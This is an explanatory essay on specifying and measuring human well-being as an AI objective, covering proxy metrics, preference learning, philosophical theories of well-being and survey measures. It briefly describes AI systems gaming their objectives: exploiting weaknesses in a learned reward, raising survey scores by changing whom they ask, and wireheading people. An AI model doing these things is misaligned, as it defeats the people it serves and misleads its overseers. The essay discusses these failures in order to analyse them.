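# Human well-being and enhancement as objectives for AI systems: specifying them, measuring them, and the difficulty of a universal metric

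## What it takes to turn well-being into an objective

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Economists often call it welfare. Writers who think of it as several goods, such as health, relationships, meaning and character, tend to call it flourishing. Psychologists developed survey measures of it in the late twentieth century, and governments have since used them in making policy. A more recent idea is to make well-being the goal of AI systems. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) criticises most AI systems for optimising adoption, engagement, productivity or financial return. These are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, and the paper argues that flourishing should be the main test of success instead. A related goal is cognitive enhancement, which means improving a person's capacity to perceive, remember,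 reason or decide, whether by biological means or with tools.

A computer compares outcomes by comparing numbers, so to make well-being or enhancement an objective, somebody has to supply a number, or at least a ranking, that stands for a better life or a better mind. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook, describes the most ambitious version, a "general purpose wellbeing function" that would assign a value to every action open to an AI system according to its effect on people. Its designers would have to decide how much present discomfort (studying, exercise) future happiness can justify, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk is acceptable. The function would also have to cover billions of lives. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life holds roughly half a billion waking moments, if the felt present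 lasts about three seconds.

### How a system uses an objective function

An objective function assigns each outcome a number, which a system is designed to make as large as possible. A route planner, for example, lists the possible routes, scores each by its negative travel time, and returns the one with the highest score. A learning system uses the score during training. It produces an output, the function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The trained system may not contain the function itself, only behavior that the function shaped. In both cases, anything the function leaves out does not count toward the score.

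In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the "standard model" of AI, in which designers fix a known objective and the machine optimises it. This works well for chess, where the rules fully define winning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that outside such artificial settings, designers are very unlikely to state an objective completely and correctly enough to guarantee that a more capable machine will do good by pursuing it.

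Facebook's change to its News Feed, announced around the end of 2017, shows how much a working objective can differ from what it stands for. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Facebook among its funders, reconstructs the steps. Research suggested that talking with people one cares about is good for well-being, while passive scrolling may be bad for it. Mark Zuckerberg therefore told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". A panel of thousands of users reported which content they had found meaningful, and engineers trained a model to predict those reports and used its predictions to rank posts. Users had no say in the choice of metric. The company estimated that a related change to its video product cut time on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, so it really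 had changed what it was optimising for. Facebook published no evaluation of the effect on well-being, so it is unknown whether anybody's improved.

### Writing the goal down, or learning it

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants to make a system promote happiness directly, using a function that scores possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human potential, is not enough, because those concepts need definitions too. The definitions must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom thinks the same holds for justice, freedom or democracy.

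In practice, then, a programmer who writes such a goal by hand will usually build it from things that computers already record: minutes of use, survey answers, hospital admissions. Another way out is to choose a different target that is easier to compute. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective around people's power to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, with built-in aversion to inequality and risk. An algorithm can calculate it from a model of the world without knowing what makes anyone happy. They would have the system maximise it only "softly", which means roughly that it favours high-scoring actions without always taking the very highest. Their claim for it is guarded: it might be a beneficial objective, and a safer one than aiming at utility directly. ("Utility" here is a number for how good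 an outcome is for a person; economists also use the word for how strongly a person prefers it.)

Instead of writing the goal by hand, designers can learn it from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Any hand-written reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough one often produces behaviour that earns the reward without giving people what they wanted. So they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a score that predicted the answers, and the agent trained to maximise that score. People went on judging new clips during training, which kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip,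 a task for which nobody had a clear idea how to write the reward.

This meets Bostrom's demand literally, because a neural network consists entirely of arithmetic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought from the start that the demand was overblown. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his reply that understanding ethics as people do is one of AI's easier problems, and that a machine able to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. Later work has supported him on this point. The AI Safety Book describes a model that learned from human ratings to score written scenarios for pleasantness. In a trolley problem, where a train is heading for three people and a lever would divert it towards one, the model gave −4.6 to pulling the lever and −7.9 to leaving it alone. It gave −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in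 charger.

Davis went further, though, and said it was hard to see what technical difficulty would remain in getting a machine that understands morality to follow it. This claim is much weaker, because a system can have an excellent model of what people mean by happiness and still maximise whatever quantity its designers put in the objective. A commenter on the same post distinguished three tasks: working out what we want, expressing it formally, and making the machine pursue it. Learned scores help a great deal with the second task, but they don't settle what the human judges should have been asked to judge.

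### What the numbers mean

The scores −4.6, −6 and −7.9 rank three scenarios, but the differences between the scores are meaningful only if the measure is cardinal. An ordinal measure gives only the order of outcomes, as the Mohs scale does for the hardness of minerals, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the classification that most scientists still use, after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure sensation. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. For the kind he called an interval scale, which is what "cardinal" means here, the permitted change is a positive affine one. Take a rating r and replace it with

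w = a + b r, where b is greater than 0.

The constant a moves the zero point and b changes the size of the unit. For any two outcomes, a cancels out:

w₁ − w₂ = b (r₁ − r₂).

Since b is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the order stays as it was. Now divide one difference by another, and b cancels as well:

(w₁ − w₂) / (w₃ − w₄) = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₃ − r₄).

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how to score search engines, illustrates the rule with temperature, where F = 32 + (9/5)C. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, because the zero on each scale is a convention. In the same way, a cardinal satisfaction scale would justify saying that one person's gain was twice another's, but not that someone at 8 is twice as well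 off as someone at 4.

By Stevens's test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still does its job after somebody squares every number on it. Squaring keeps individual scores in order but can change which group has the higher average. Suppose one pair of people report 5 and 5, an average of 5, and another pair report 1 and 8, an average of 4.5. After squaring, the averages are 25 and 32.5, and the second pair is ahead. Averaging ratings therefore assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that on a 1 to 7 agreement scale there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 matches the step from 6 to 7. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data anyway, often with fruitful results, and Stevens asked only that they be cautious.

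There is now some quantitative evidence for his caution. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested experimentally how people use such scales and found that the steps were only mildly unequal. They then reproduced more than 40,000 published estimates, mostly from research on well-being, to see how uneven steps could change them. The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but its size relative to other effects often changed.

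### Evaluating, choosing, maximising

How much that weakness matters depends on what the measure is for. The least demanding use is evaluation, where researchers want to know whether a system already in use has made people better or worse off. They need a sound comparison with what would have happened without the system, and a measure that usually shows correctly whether well-being rose or fell. They can also check a strange result against other evidence before anyone acts on it.

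Choosing between designs requires more of the measure, which has to rank the candidates correctly. If the designs affect several people, it will probably also have to reflect the size of gains and losses. Still, there are only a few candidates, and people made them and can examine each one before deciding.

Using the measure as the quantity a system maximises is far harder. The system searches through outputs that no person has examined, so the measure has to be right about unfamiliar cases as well as ordinary ones. When the system compares thousands of options, those that the measure overrates also tend to rank highest. If the score comes from a survey, the system could raise it by changing whom it asks, or when. Partnership on AI expects optimising for survey responses alone to fail in predictable ways, although it favours using such surveys alongside other research.

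An evaluator who asks whether unemployment lowers life satisfaction needs only the sign of the effect, but a system that weighs job security against income needs an exchange rate between them. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this rate shifts a good deal under plausible readings of the scale. Decisions under uncertainty also depend on how the scale is read. An even chance of 0 or 9 averages 4.5, which beats a certain 4. Taking square roots of the scores preserves the order of outcomes, but the gamble then averages 1.5 against a certain 2, so a system that maximises expected scores would switch to the certain outcome.

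Ruan and colleagues illustrate the wide gap between these uses. In their introduction, they call for flourishing to become a "governing objective function" for AI. But their measure, Return on Flourishing, is for now a proposal for evaluation, and they do not present it as a ready-made reward function. It compares what a system adds to people's flourishing with its costs and risks, and includes safeguards so that gains in one part of life cannot hide serious losses in another. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated its weights or tried it in the field.

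A well-being score can also play a more modest role in a running system. The AI Safety Book suggests leaving the system's main goal alone and using the score as a filter, which subtracts a penalty from any action that scores below a threshold. It uses a real incident as an example: when a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a partly plugged-in charger. A filter has to detect seriously harmful actions like this one, but it doesn't have to rank good ones.

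### Two study assistants

Suppose a company has two designs for a study assistant. Design A gives students the answers, and Design B coaches them to find the answers themselves. Three users report their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 under each design.

| User | Design A (gives answers) | Design B (coaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 20 | 19 |

Design A is ahead by one point. That lead settles the matter only if the company made a series of decisions well. The order of those decisions matters because a careful later step cannot restore what an earlier one discarded.

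The company must first have decided what counts as well-being. If life satisfaction is all that matters, the table may be enough. On some other accounts, learning to think for herself is good for Chloe whether or not it shows in her rating. The ratings also have to reflect how the users' lives are going, rather than relief at a finished essay, and each step on the scale has to represent about the same difference in well-being. Finally, the company must be able to compare well-being between people. Applying the same affine change to all three users' ratings would not alter which total is higher, because 3a + 20b is always more than 3a + 19b when b is positive. But the table doesn't show whether Ana and Chloe use the scale in the same way.

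The parts of a life need weights as well. A single satisfaction question leaves the weighting to whoever answers it, whereas a company that scored health, friendships and learning separately would have to choose the weights itself. It also has to combine different people's ratings. Moving from Design A to Design B lowers Ana's rating by three points and raises Ben's and Chloe's by one each. A plain sum treats her loss as larger than their combined gains, regardless of who was worse off to begin with. If the company then trains the assistant on such ratings, it rewards whatever makes students report higher numbers, and is no longer choosing between two products that its staff understand. Even in that simpler choice, Design A leads by only one point in total, so Design B would come out ahead if just one of A's three ratings were a little more than a point too high.

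## Deciding what counts as well-being

The company with two study assistants could not tell whether its ratings were enough, because it had not decided what they should measure. Philosophical theories of well-being cover only what is good for a person in itself, which excludes money because it helps only through what it buys. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted these theories into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls standard but argues against. According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

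A hypothetical case shows how much the definition of well-being can matter. Leo talks with a companion chatbot for about five hours every evening. He knows it is a program, enjoys the conversations, and wants to continue. Over the past year he has stopped answering his friends, and most of them have stopped writing. The company that runs the chatbot can set it to encourage long sessions or to nudge him towards seeing people, and wants to do whichever is better for him.

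### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and in nothing else. Pleasure here means any experience that feels good, so solving a problem counts along with food and sex. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and its duration. If pleasant experiences have positive intensities and painful ones negative, the total for a life is

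H = i₁d₁ + i₂d₂ + … + iₙdₙ,

where i is the intensity of each experience and d is how long it lasts. John Stuart Mill defended a modified version, and Fred Feldman and Roger Crisp are among the view's recent defenders.

To apply hedonism, a system would need information about how each period of a person's life feels, and would have to predict how later periods would feel under each option. Surveys can supply some of this information, and so can models trained on people's ratings. The AI Safety Book describes models trained on ratings of video clips and written scenarios.

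Suppose an hour with the chatbot gives Leo pleasure of intensity 3, an hour with friends 5, and an hour alone 1. Five hours with the chatbot total 15, while two hours with friends and three alone total 13. The difference is 2 an evening, or 730 a year, so a hedonist would favour long sessions unless losing his friends reduces Leo's later pleasure by more than that, perhaps in an illness when nobody visits. To a hedonist, the absence of a person at the other end of the conversation matters only if it changes how Leo feels.

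Adding up pleasure in this way implies that a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a fulfilling human life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Crisp imagines a soul choosing between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 1,000 units a year and the oyster's is worth one, the oyster's life is better once it passes 80,000 years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted. Mill avoids this consequence by arguing that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, something besides pleasantness adds value, and the view is no longer hedonism.

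Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a more serious problem for the view that pleasure is all that matters to well-being. The machine would give someone whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. They would not know they were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine offers only the experience of doing so. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would be hard to see what a person could lose by plugging in.

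Hedonists question how much this reluctance proves. Some of it may come from a preference for the status quo, since people told they are already on the machine are much more likely to want to stay. Crisp's deeper reply is that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game while monitoring how much they enjoy it. They get more pleasure if they believe such activities are valuable in themselves. A hedonist can therefore explain why the belief is so widespread without accepting it.

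This defence is respectable, and Crisp is right that a quick run through the thought experiment does not refute hedonism. But the defence is less reassuring when H is a machine's objective. The argument for pursuing pleasure indirectly depends on a limit of human attention, which does not constrain a system that can act on the brain from outside. The AI Safety Book warns that a powerful system told to increase happiness might "wirehead" people. The term originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with an electrode, and now also covers other shortcuts such as drugs.

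### Getting what one wants

On the desire theory, it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad for them not to. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds two details that matter for computing it: stronger desires count for more, and a desire counts as fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person never finds out. The theory can therefore explain simply what is wrong with the experience machine. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want by hallucinating that they have written one.

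In its summative form, the theory gives a life the score

D = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ,

where s is the strength of a desire and f is +1 if the world matches it and −1 if it doesn't. Defenders of desire theories include the philosophers Peter Singer and R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi, for whom a person's own wants and preferences were the ultimate test of what is good for that person. Economists had a practical motive too. They found pleasure hard to measure, whereas choices are visible and seem to reveal preferences.

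Software companies can easily observe users' choices, and their logs show Leo's five hours a night. But Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from finding it truly appealing. A usage log records the disposition, and a system applying the theory may also need evidence of the appeal. It would also need to know Leo's other desires. If he still hopes to marry, or to stay close to his brother, the evenings with the chatbot may frustrate those desires and could be worse for him overall. Heathwood gives the example of a cherry pie that he is dying to eat, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. Eating it is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill would frustrate so many of his other desires. If Leo has no strong competing desires, though, the theory favours continuing the evenings.

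Parfit showed how adding up fulfilled desires can give the wrong result. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but produces an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning. Supplies are free and unlimited, so each morning adds a large fulfilled desire to the total, D. Few people would accept the offer, even though it would raise D. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. This solves the drug case, since most people do not want to be addicts, but Heathwood asks how the remedy applies to people who never form such broad desires.

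Another difficulty for desire theories is that people want things that never affect their lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for outcomes that require the person to exist, but that excludes a devoted fan's desire for her team to win. Heathwood instead counts a fulfilled desire only if the person is aware that it has been fulfilled, which implies that a wife's affair does her husband no harm if he never discovers it. Some desire theorists prefer to accept that the stranger's cure benefits Parfit.

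These puzzles are at the edge of the theory for philosophers, but designers face them early. Without a restriction, a system could raise Leo's score by causing events on another continent that he will never hear of. With the awareness restriction, it could spare him a harm by making sure he never learns of it.

### Wants that shrink to fit

If Leo says that he doesn't want his friends back, we can ask whether he stopped wanting them before or after they stopped writing. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. Jon Elster's example was the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had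 in mind an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting what one cannot have. He objected that preferences formed this way are not autonomous.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with what deprivation does to people's expectations. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving. Vasanti came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity and to help other battered women report their cases to the police. A system that inferred her interests from her choices during the marriage could have missed most of what was wrong with her life. Asking about her feelings might not have helped much, since *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2007) reports that the same argument applies to people's assessments of their own satisfaction and happiness.

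Desire theorists can reply that adaptation usually leaves a person with fewer and weaker desires, so fulfilling all of them still adds up to less than a richer life would offer. This reply works for cases of resignation, but not for someone like Leo, whose adapted desires are strong. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the actual-desire form of the theory against many supposedly bad desires, including artificially aroused ones, by arguing that each is either not really defective or defective in a way that the theory allows. But in his later survey he concedes that the theory may be unable to explain what is unfortunate about someone who gets everything he wants only because he has stopped wanting anything else.

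### What one would want with better information

A more common response is the informed-desire theory, which holds that what is good for someone is getting what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Henry Sidgwick formulated a view of this kind without finally endorsing it, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed others. Crisp illustrates the theory's appeal with the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. The orphan could leave to be a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he has no idea what those lives are like, so his actual desire is a poor guide to what would be best for him.

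Even desire theories can disagree with each other about Leo. He wants to continue, so on the actual-desire theory the company should probably let the sessions run long. If he could vividly appreciate what ten more years of this would be like, he might want his friends back, and then on the informed-desire theory the company should nudge him towards them. The two theories also need very different data. The company can observe what Leo does and ask him what he wants, but it can't observe what he would want if he were better informed. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises the same problem for the "libertarian paternalism" of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, arguing that the preferences it relies on are too idealised to guide a planner in practice.

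Even a perfect prediction of what an informed Leo would want might not help the real Leo. James Griffin remarked that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with an untrained palate, would not benefit him. Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. An informed Leo might recommend dinner with one old friend rather than a crowded party. But he might also despise the actual Leo and wish him ill. If the theory then stipulates that the informed Leo wants only what is good for the actual Leo, it is circular, because it was supposed to explain what is good for Leo.

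Suppose the company goes ahead anyway and builds a model of an idealised Leo. The designers can't give it all the facts, so they must choose which ones to include and how vividly to present each. Statistics on loneliness and health push the model in one direction, and a vivid preview of awkward dinners with people Leo has ignored for a year pushes it in the other.

They also have to say what counts as good reasoning. The model may predict that Leo would choose company if they treat his shyness as an irrational fear and remove it, but that he would choose the chatbot if they treat it as part of who he is. Finally, they have to decide when the reflection ends. The model might show Leo missing his friends after a week of reflection, but content with solitude after another year. The idea of informed desire gives no reason to treat either answer as final. A designer could keep adjusting these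 settings until the model gave the answer she had expected.

More information also does not guarantee sensible desires. Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and it is hard to see why knowing all the facts must change her mind. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect it to are assuming that idealisation removes desires for things not worth having. If so, they are relying on a standard of good that does not depend on desire.

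### Goods on a list

Objective-list theorists openly state their standard for well-being as a list of goods, each of which makes a life better in its own right. The list might include knowledge, friendship, achievement and health, and it usually includes happiness. James Griffin and John Finnis each defended such a list. Thomas Hurka explains what belongs on it with a single idea that goes back to Aristotle, the perfection of human nature.

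A system could apply such a theory without knowing much about Leo's feelings or wants. It would need the list, a test for whether he has each good, and some way of weighing them. Friendship is on most lists, so he has lost something this year even if he doesn't mind. Testing for friendship is not trivial, though, because someone also has to define it. The chatbot might qualify if friendship means regular, affectionate conversation, but probably not if it requires someone who cares how Leo is.

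Critics find this elitist, since it implies that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Parfit and Joseph Raz, among others, considered hybrid accounts, on which a listed good benefits someone only if the person also enjoys or wants it. On a hybrid view, friendships that bored Leo would not benefit him. Others put autonomy on the list, so that pushing him into a social life would reduce his well-being in that respect. The AI Safety Book notes that if happiness and autonomy can override everything else, it becomes unclear whether the list still has many independent goods on it.

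Crisp adds that a theory of well-being does not by itself justify interference. Someone can believe that solitude is bad for Leo and also that nobody may make him give it up. This answers the charge of paternalism for a person who holds both beliefs. But a system whose only objective is the list has nothing equivalent to the second belief unless its designers add a rule about consent that does not depend on the score.

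The lists also differ. Finnis's basic goods include religion and play. The psychologist Martin Seligman, who proposed his list as the subject of positive psychology, includes only positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The only way to choose between lists is reflective judgement, which can be wrong. Crisp points out that hedonists and desire theorists rely on judgement too, since no experiment shows that pleasure is the only thing that matters. The reliance is more obvious with a list because its author has to make several such judgements explicitly.

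### Capabilities

Sen looked for a way to assess people's lives that didn't depend on their contentment or their possessions. He began to work it out in *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a lecture at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts his example of two people with the same resources, one of whom is disabled. She has to spend much of her share on a wheelchair and can still go only where it can go, so she is able to do less than the other person.

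The resulting approach has two central terms. Functionings are what a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or voting. Capabilities are the real opportunities to achieve them. A woman with a legal right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Sen used fasting to show why the distinction matters. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten more.

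For Leo, what matters is whether he could still have friends if he wanted them. If two or three would be glad to hear from him tonight, he is more like someone who is fasting, and his solitude is a use of a freedom he still has. If a year of silence has ended those friendships and he no longer knows how to begin new ones, he has lost a capability, even if he says he doesn't miss it. To tell the difference, the company would need to know what would happen if Leo tried, which is much harder to find out than how many messages he sent last month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. Opportunities also have to be available together. A poor single parent may be able to take a job or look after her children, but not both.

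Aiming at capabilities makes the charge of paternalism weaker, because people remain free not to use them, but someone still has to choose which capabilities to include. Nussbaum defends a list of ten to which she thinks every human being is entitled, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She accepts that her list conflicts with many people's actual preferences, including some women's preferences about their own lives. Sen has consistently refused to endorse a fixed list drawn up by theorists without public discussion, but he has never explained in detail how that discussion should produce one. In *The helicopter view* (Crooked Timber, 2014), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being, so a designer who adopts it must still do most of the work of specifying well-being.

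### Ordinary options and extreme ones

These disagreements make little difference to most everyday decisions. People tend to want things that others would also call worthwhile, and to be happier when they get them. Treating a toothache relieves pain, gives the patient what she wants and restores her health. Heathwood observes that almost everyone wants the standard items on objective lists, such as knowledge and friendship, so a desire theorist and a list theorist will usually recommend the same things for different reasons.

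The theories agree because of the lives people normally lead, and none of them guarantees that agreement. The scores below are hypothetical and can't be compared across columns.

| Option | Pleasure | Desires fulfilled | Listed goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated toothache | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet evening at home | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Electrode in the brain's pleasure centre | 100 | 5 | 0 |
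| Parfit's drug, in endless supply | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Compulsory programme of study and company | 2 | 1 | 100 |

The three ordinary options come in the same order in every column. A designer who tested her system only on those would see it choose dinner with friends each time, and could not tell which theory she had built into it. With all six options available, the columns have three different winners. (The compulsory programme wins only on a list that leaves out autonomy.)

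Ordinary life contains few options like the last three, mainly because they are hard to bring about, but a system that searches widely looks for these exceptions. Adding options can never lower the highest available score and can raise it a great deal. However, a high pleasure score does not ensure that friendship or desire fulfillment stays high too. If the system can also change what people want, it has more ways to raise the score.

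A life can also rate very highly under two of the theories but not under the third. Van Cleave's *Human well-being* gives the example of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the controllers condition citizens from childhood to want only what the society will give them, and a drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness. The citizens have plenty of pleasure and get almost everything they want, but anyone with autonomy on their list would say that they lack something important. Leo's evenings are a much milder example, since the chatbot gives him some of the pleasure of company, and what he says he wants, without the friends.

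## Getting a number from one person

After the chatbot company has chosen a theory of well-being, it still needs a number for how well Leo's life is going. Researchers have four main ways to get one: asking people to rate their lives, recording how they feel during the day, seeing which gambles they would accept, and asking how many years of life they would give up for better health. These methods can give conflicting results for the same person.

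### Asking people to rate their lives

Since 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer from 0 to 10. The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists these and other questions that economists commonly use. Marriage researchers, gerontologists and other non-economists designed such questions, so there is no particular reason to expect the answers to match what an economist means by utility.

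An overall rating lets Leo weigh his friends, his health and his evenings as he sees fit. It also reflects some experience of how things turned out, whereas a choice reflects only what he expected. Ratings are therefore useful where people predict badly. They are also useful for things people didn't choose, such as a death in the family or the country they were born in.

The period a rating covers is less clear. Leo might answer 7 because this month is pleasant, or because he expects the next ten years to be. Economists have read answers to the same American happiness question both ways, and the choice can greatly change the estimated cost of an event. Suppose a survey links unemployment to a drop of 0.6 points and an extra £10,000 a year to a rise of 0.2. Unemployment then goes with the same drop as earning £30,000 less a year. If ratings cover only the present year, a year of unemployment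 costs £30,000. But if ratings also cover the years ahead, and people who earn more now will keep earning more, the 0.2 points reflect an extra £10,000 in every one of those years. The same year of unemployment then costs £30,000 a year for the rest of the person's life.

Results can also depend on who answers. The Office for National Statistics had a response rate of 17 per cent in early 2023, and Benjamin and colleagues warn that problems with samples and survey design can reverse a study's conclusions.

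### Recording feelings during the day

A hedonist would rather know how Leo feels from hour to hour than what he thinks of his life. Experience sampling comes closest to measuring this. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) calls it the gold standard for measuring emotional well-being. In the study that paper re-examined, 33,391 employed American adults received prompts on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks. Each time, they answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from very bad to very good.

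Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues proposed day reconstruction in 2004 as a less burdensome approximation. At the end of the day, participants fill in an hourly log of what they did, whom they were with and how they felt. The hedonist's sum requires the intensity and duration of feelings, and the company could read both from Leo's log. The log would show his five hours with the chatbot at 3.

Such a log can still make a worthwhile life look bad. Someone looking after a small child may record many tired, irritable hours and still say, sincerely, that her life is a 9. Economists have rarely used day reconstruction, partly because it is expensive and partly because they mostly study things that change slowly, such as income.

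### Choosing between gambles

For desire theorists, the natural evidence of well-being is what people prefer, but a list of preferences only ranks the options. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get a cardinal measure from people's preferences among risky options.

Imagine three ways Leo's next year could go. The best, for him, is having his old friends back. The worst is having neither friends nor chatbot, and having the chatbot alone is in between. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Now offer him a choice between the chatbot for certain and a gamble that brings his friends back with probability p and otherwise leaves him with nobody. If p is close to 1 he takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 he keeps the chatbot. Suppose he finds the two equally good when p is 0.6. The utility of the chatbot is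 then

u = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

This number also predicts other choices. An even chance of friends or nobody has an expected utility of 0.5, so Leo should turn it down and keep the chatbot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, a single set of utilities accounts for all of them. (One condition is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a half chance of A to a half chance of B when the other possible outcome is the same.) These utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, so we can compare the sizes of the differences between them. For Leo, the gain from nobody to the chatbot is 0.6, which is one and a half times the gain from the chatbot to his friends.

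But Leo's 0.6 also reflects his attitude to risk. A more cautious man might insist on a 90 per cent chance before giving up the chatbot, even if having his friends back would greatly improve his life. His chatbot would score 0.9, and a system that treated that score as a measure of well-being would wrongly infer that his friends would add little. As with any choice, Leo may also be wrong about what either outcome would be like.

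### Trading years for health

Health economists need to compare treatments that make patients feel better with treatments that keep them alive longer. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year in full health. To find out what a year in worse health is worth, they can use a time trade-off. They ask someone to imagine ten years with, say, constant back pain, and then ask how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, a year with the pain counts as 0.7 of a QALY. An operation that raised this to 0.9 for ten years would add

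10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2 QALYs,

as much as two extra years of perfect health.

This method uses time where a gamble uses probability, which introduces different distortions. People who care little about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of life, which makes the back pain look worse than it is. A mother determined to see her children grow up may refuse to give up any, so her pain will seem not to matter. QALYs also cover only health, so Leo's lost friendships would lower his score only if they made him ill, or depressed enough to count as ill.

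The WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, also multiplies quality by time but takes the quality from a survey. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. If Leo's rating rose from 5 to 7 and stayed there for three years, he would gain six WELLBYs, whether the cause was surgery or a reunion. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite the British Treasury's Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, as an example of government policy that draws on well-being scales. The Treasury's supplementary guidance of 2021 lets officials value a policy's effects in WELLBYs.

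### Different numbers for the same person

If a person's feelings, ratings and choices all rose and fell together, the company could use whichever was cheapest to measure. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) compared feelings and ratings in the same people in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, using more than 450,000 responses that Gallup collected from American residents in 2008 and 2009. Respondents placed their lives on the ladder and said whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, sadness and worry during much of the previous day. People higher on the ladder had only a slight tendency to have had better days. Every correlation between the ladder and the emotions was below 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match.

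The two measures also gave very different weights to people's circumstances. Each figure in the table is the difference associated with a circumstance, divided by the difference associated with roughly four times the income.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Spent yesterday alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |
| Headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Married | 0.66 | 0.32 |
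| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |

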